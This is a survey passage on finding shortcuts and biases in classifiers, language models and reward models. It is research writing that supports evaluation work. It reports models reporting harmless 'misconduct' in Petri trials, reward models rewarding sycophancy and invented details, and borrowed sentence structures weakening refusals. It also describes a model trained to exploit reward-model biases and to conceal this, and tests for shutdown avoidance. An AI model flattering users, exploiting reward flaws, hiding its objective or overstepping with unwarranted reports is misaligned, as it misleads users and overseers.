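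| Type of shortcut or gap | Hand-written tests | AdaTest | Word searches | Grammar | Patterns as code | Error clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word ("nobody") | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found | Untested |
| Phrase or combination ("4/10") | Untested | Untested | Found (planted) | Found | Missed | Untested |
| Sentence-pair structure | Found | Untested | Missed | Found (word swaps, not overlap) | Found (overlap) | Untested |
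| Topic or style | Untested | Found (topic) | Missed (style) | Missed (style) | Missed (style) | Untested |
| Capability absent from the data | Found | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

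## Does the comparison change for general-purpose language models?

Every classifier in the comparison so far had a known training set and a short list of labels, so anyone could count how often "nobody" appears in examples labeled "contradiction". Outsiders can't do this for a general-purpose model such as GPT-4o, because its developer keeps the training text private. It also translates, writes code and answers medical questions, so there is no single set of labels for a pattern to predict. And because it answers in free text, a person or another program has to judge whether an answer is wrong.

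Searches like those of Friedman and colleagues start from labelled examples, which an outsider no longer has with general-purpose models. Hand-written tests need only access to the model, so the change seems to favour them.

Private training data also make repairs harder. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) study how to remove a shortcut without retraining, once someone has named it. A second model edits the input to change the shortcut, for example by replacing "Spielberg" with other names, and the method takes a weighted average of the predictions for the edited versions. They prove that the best predictor that ignores the shortcut is an average of this kind. But the right weights depend on the training data, and in general nobody can work them out from the model and unlabelled test examples. Their program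 chooses among several ways of averaging and performs nearly as well as models fine-tuned on balanced data.

### Sentence structure as a clue to the answer

Large language models still use some of the shortcuts found in earlier models. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) summarises 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that large models relied on lexical overlap, subsequences, constituents, negation, position and style. All of these except position and style are NLI shortcuts known from HANS and SNLI, so the results don't show whether large models have others that nobody has thought of.

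A newer candidate shortcut is the link between a question's grammatical structure and its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) first planted this shortcut. They took facts from a database based on Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or who directed a film, and gave each of 17 kinds of fact its own sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the subject. For example, they wrote that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country.

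They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples. They then asked for the same facts, using either the usual sentence structure or one that the models had seen only with another kind of fact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the largest instruction-tuned model.

| Wording | Usual structure | Structure from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
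| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84 | 50 |

Accuracy fell by more than half when a question about the same place or film used the sentence structure of a question about another kind of fact. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the structure stayed the same. The 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, so greater size did not prevent the problem.

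The model still needed more than grammar. In the planted experiment, its accuracy on nonsense like "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" was only 13 percent. The paper's opening example, in which a model answers that question with "France" as if it were "Where is Paris located?", is therefore not typical. The paraphrases also show that the largest model could usually handle an unfamiliar structure, but it did much worse with one it had learned to associate with something else.

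Shaib and colleagues then looked for the shortcut in models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a collection of instructions that presents each dataset in a fixed set of wordings. They ran each item with every wording and called the wordings that gave a correct answer "in-domain" and the rest "cross-domain". They then reworded both groups. The table shows the percentage correct after rewording with synonyms.

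| Model | Sentiment140 (tweets), in-domain | Sentiment140, cross-domain | E-SNLI (inference), in-domain | E-SNLI, cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 | 48 | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 44 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 | 44 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33 | 33 | 84 | 81 |

This procedure would probably find a gap even in a model that had never linked structure to subject. It labels a wording cross-domain because the model failed on it. If the model failed because the instruction didn't make clear which answers were allowed, it would probably fail on a version with synonyms too, since that version would be just as unclear.

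Some of the results also don't meet the paper's own criterion, that a model relying on structure should do well on antonyms and random words when the structure is familiar. On the tweets, GPT-4o-mini got only 50 percent right with antonyms and 25 percent with random words, which looks more like reliance on particular words. On E-SNLI, GPT-4o scored 89 percent with random words and 44 percent with synonyms, which fits neither explanation. Part of the problem may be that Shaib and colleagues scored free text by searching each output for the correct option, so an answer that mentioned all three options would apparently have counted as correct.

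Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2, and they did not test reasoning models. The experiment with a planted shortcut is good evidence that a large language model can learn it, but the evidence that commercial models have learned it is much weaker. The question matters for safety as well as accuracy, because they also found that borrowed sentence structures can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

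People and programs both contributed to this work. The researchers had the idea of linking structure to subject. Existing software can extract the most frequent structures from a dataset, but it would not have produced that idea by itself.

### When a test leaks into training

Companies train general-purpose models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include published tests and their answers. A model can then score well by recalling the answers. *Lost in Inference* searched training text for items from HANS, but outsiders can't search a closed model's training text.

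*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) treats recall of this kind as a shortcut inside the network. The method compares models and changes their internal activity to find the neurons that inflate test scores, then alters those neurons to get a more accurate score. The evidence comes from two older designs, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, fine-tuned to simulate the leak. The neurons differed greatly between the two designs, so the method may not work as well on other models.

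Leakage reduces the advantage that hand-written tests have with closed models. Refilling a template with new words doesn't help if the model has already learned the template. Programs that write new tests for every run avoid memorised answers, but the scores are harder to compare because two models may get tests of different difficulty.

### Patterns in preference data

Automatic searches are easier to apply to reward models, which developers use at a later stage of training. Developers commonly collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and train a reward model to predict these judgements. The reward model gives any answer a score, and developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. A reward model does a single task and returns a number, so it resembles a classifier much more than a chatbot does. If it gives high scores to answers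 with a superficial feature, the language model may learn to write answers with that feature.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first half of *UNMASK* to RewardBench2, a six-part benchmark that measures how well reward models tell preferred answers from rejected ones. This half of the method proposes patterns as code and tests their correlation with labels. The table shows some of the patterns Ravuru and Srivastava found. The last column gives the percentage of answers matching each pattern that have the verdict shown.

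| Part | Pattern in the answer | Verdict | Odds ratio | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82 |
| Focus | "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase, after a prompt about personal information | Preferred | 161 | 100 |
| Safety | Apology, such as "sorry" | Preferred | 25.5 | 89 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 | 86 |
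| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.83 | 47 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84 |

The percentages for the other answers can be calculated from the odds ratios. In Focus, 82 percent of answers longer than 300 words were rejected, so their odds of rejection were 0.82 / 0.18 = 4.56. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.39 gives odds of 0.71 for the shorter answers, so about 42 percent of them were rejected. By the same calculation, about 24 percent of the Safety answers without an apology were preferred, compared with 89 percent of those with one.

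The odds ratio of 161 should be read with more caution. The paper's main text attributes it to apologetic refusals in general, but the detailed results attribute it to refusals of prompts about personal information. If every such answer had been preferred, the odds ratio would have been infinite, so the figure must depend on rounding or a statistical correction. Refusing is also often the right response to a request for someone's personal information, so the pattern is partly a genuine feature, like "superb" in a film review. It would become a shortcut if a reward model favoured "sorry" even in answers to harmless questions.

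Ravuru and Srivastava tested no model on RewardBench2, so their search doesn't show whether any reward model relies on the patterns it found. These patterns are properties of the benchmark, although they describe the results as recovering known reward-model biases. In the Focus and Ties parts of RewardBench2, longer answers tend to be the rejected ones, whereas the well-known length bias favors long answers. A reward model with that bias would lose points on these parts, and one that penalized long answers would gain points for the wrong reason.

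In Precise_IF, the part about following exact instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns was significant. Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether this part contains no superficial patterns or only ones their code can't express. A feature that makes an answer follow one prompt's instruction could make it violate another's.

### Testing reward models by hand

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models directly. Four were at or near the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Fein and colleagues decided in advance which biases to look for.

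The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, since a solution can be longer without becoming less correct. Each problem had a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (both averaged under 190 words) and a wordy version of the correct solution, which averaged 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is concise or wordy. The DeBERTa model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models favoured the concise version and sometimes scored a concise incorrect solution above a wordy correct one.

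The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this created the new bias. Extra training on HANS-style examples had likewise replaced one crude rule with another in BERT. Researchers who had decided in advance to test only for a preference for long answers would have missed the new bias.

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. Adding the phrase to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average, and all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. In another test, the position of the correct answer among the options affected every model.

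To test for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user regardless of the facts, they added a right or wrong suggestion from the user to each question and measured how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer. As a control, they used only questions on which the model had given the correct answer the highest score before the suggestion was added.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agreed with a right suggestion (%) |
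|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

Each model had ranked the correct answer first without the suggestion, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it ranked a wrong answer higher with the suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B made this switch on more than half of the questions.

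Fein and colleagues also tested writing style, which UNMASK's code can't express. They measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others, then checked whether this predicted the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some combinations of reward model and writing style it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction. This could matter if a reward model gives higher scores to a language model whose phrasing is familiar. However, they did not rewrite the same answers in different styles, so the correlations don't establish that style affected the reward.

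They could remove some of the biases without retraining. For length, they averaged a reward model's internal states for wordy answers, subtracted the average for concise ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents wordiness. They then removed that direction from the internal state h of every new answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, removing the direction p = (1, 0) from h = (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). Removing such directions reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and reduced position bias in three of the models, while average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent at most. It did not work for sycophancy, because any change that made a model agree less with wrong suggestions also made it agree less with right ones or had other drawbacks. Joshi and colleagues had encountered a similar problem when they removed word overlap from an NLI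 model.

### Searching the same reward model

An automatic search covered one of these five models, Skywork-Llama-8B. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a bias as a feature that the reward model likes and a judge dislikes. (This is Atticus Wang, not the Tianlu Wang of the word search.) The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for people. For a feature A, such as bold text, they compute two numbers:

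R(A) = average of [reward for the answer with A − reward for the answer without A]

J(A) = share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the answer with A

A tie counts as half a win for each answer. A is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. The search works as follows:

1. People write 20 topics, such as requests for opinions on politicians. A language model turns each topic into many prompts.
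2. Several open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model reads the answers and scores and suggests features that are more common in high-scoring answers.
4. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The program computes R(A) and J(A), keeps the most promising features and asks for variations on them. It can repeat this step several times.
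5. The program tests the remaining features on new prompts with three rewriting models from different companies. People then remove duplicates and anything that they don't consider undesirable.

The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

The most surprising candidate was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which a person writing tests would be unlikely to think of. The search began with a single answer with a typing error, which led the program to suggest spelling mistakes as a feature. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with spelling mistakes (R = −0.40) and even lower scores to those with repeated words (−0.76), but it gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words (0.91). The program then tried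 triple spaces, which had a reward difference of 0.41, and the judge preferred those answers in only 3 percent of comparisons.

People still had to interpret some results, and in one case their guess led to a more useful description than the search had given. For prompts about made-up events, the search reported that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with brief quotations attributed to a named official. Atticus Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of a broader preference for invented details, and wrote a test for it themselves. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the altered answers in only 15.6 percent of comparisons.

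Other candidates included advice to speak with a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, and a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour to the police. Many people would consider these helpful in at least some conversations, so whether they count as biases depends heavily on the judge. The search can also miss a bias that the judge shares with the reward model. If Claude and the reward model both favoured unnecessary headings, J(A) would be above 0.5 and the search would discard the feature.

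### What the two approaches found on one model

Skywork-Llama-8B is a rare case of a model examined with both tests designed by people and an automatic search. The two methods found mostly different problems. Fein and colleagues found problems with length, hesitant answers, the order of options, agreement with users (sycophancy) and writing style. The search by Atticus Wang and colleagues found candidates involving spacing, invented evidence and habits specific to certain topics, such as claiming to have searched for information. One candidate, praising a conspiracy believer's vigilance as responsible scepticism, resembles sycophancy.

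Some of the difference comes from the search's instructions. Its rewriting models were told not to change an answer's length much, so it could hardly have found a length bias. The search also compared single answers, so it couldn't test for bias from the order of options. Fein and colleagues needed questions with known answers for most of their tests, so those tests couldn't cover opinions on politicians. The comparison shows that either approach would have missed much of what the other found, but not which finds more per hour of work.

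Atticus Wang and colleagues also tried to measure what their search misses. They artificially raised or lowered rewards for three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headings and lists. The language model that proposes features often suggested the right one, even when random noise almost hid the change in reward. They infer that the model was not relying only on the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. It may have suggested features that stand out in any chatbot's answers, so its success with headings is weak evidence that it can find obscure biases.

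The proposals were most often right when a fair share of the answers had the feature and a fair share did not. A feature absent from every sampled answer can't be proposed at the start, although a later variation may reach it, as happened with triple spaces. Atticus Wang and colleagues tested whether repeated variation helped by comparing it with proposing the same number of features all at once. Five rounds gave better results than one, but the researchers ran each version only once.

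*RewardExplainer* (2026) replaces the judge with human preferences. It starts from 50 pairs of answers and looks for explanations of the reward model's choices. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model disagreed with people about the pair and the explanation passed a test that changed the feature in both directions. GPT-5.5 then combines and filters the results. Comparing the reward model with people avoids relying on a language model's preferences as the standard but, like clustering errors, it will probably miss a reward model preference that usually matches people's.

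### Language models that write tests

Other programs write tests for the finished chatbot. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write and filter 154 sets of questions about behaviours such as flattering the user or expressing a desire to avoid being shut down. The researchers described each behaviour, and crowd workers agreed with most of the expected answers. Most questions offered fixed answers, so scoring was simple. The tests showed that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's political views back to them. The method made it much easier to test for a suspected behaviour, but a person still had to think of the behaviour first.

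EvalTree, from 2025, looks for a model's weaknesses in the results of an existing benchmark. A language model describes the ability that each question requires, and the program groups these descriptions into a tree that runs from broad abilities to narrow ones. It then reports the branches on which the tested model does significantly worse. Nobody has to name the weak abilities beforehand, so this is closer to automatic discovery. But somebody chose the benchmark and its scoring rule, and EvalTree can't report a weakness in an ability that no question requires. A low score on a branch also doesn't show whether the model used a shortcut or the questions were hard for it.

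Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, tests models through conversations instead of fixed questions. A person writes an instruction about what to investigate. An auditing model then plays the users and simulates the tools that the tested model can use, and a judge model scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception. In the first trial, with 111 instructions and 14 models, some models tried to report supposed misconduct that was plainly harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. They seemed to react to how the story was told rather than to any actual harm, which is much like a shortcut. The researchers had chosen to investigate reporting of misconduct, but a yes/no question about it could easily have missed this pattern.

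Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures one behaviour at a time. A person describes the behaviour, and the program invents scenarios, runs them and has a judge model score the results. To validate Bloom, Anthropic used ten models that it had deliberately given unusual behaviours, and the scores distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model. This test resembles planting shortcuts in classifiers, except that Bloom had a description of each behaviour it was looking for. The result is therefore good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour someone has described, but not that it can discover new ones.

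Most of these programs therefore test people's existing suspicions on a larger scale, and make unexpected discoveries only near those suspicions. The search of Skywork-Llama-8B went further because its users named topics instead of behaviours. People still picked the 20 topics, though, and 13 of those topics produced no candidate. With free text, the model that scores the results also makes some of the judgements previously made by the person who wrote an expected answer. A tester can check the model's judgements by reading a sample of conversations, but this takes longer than checking a list of words.

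In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers tested whether people could discover a language model's objective without being told what to look for. They trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the model's internals and training data discovered the objective. A fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not. One experiment with four teams can't establish how much each kind of access matters, but most outsiders who test a commercial model can also only send it prompts.

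Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open version of this model so that others could evaluate auditing techniques on it. It would be a fair test for automatic auditors as well as for people, but perhaps not for long, because the hidden objective is now public and may be in the training data of auditing models trained since then.
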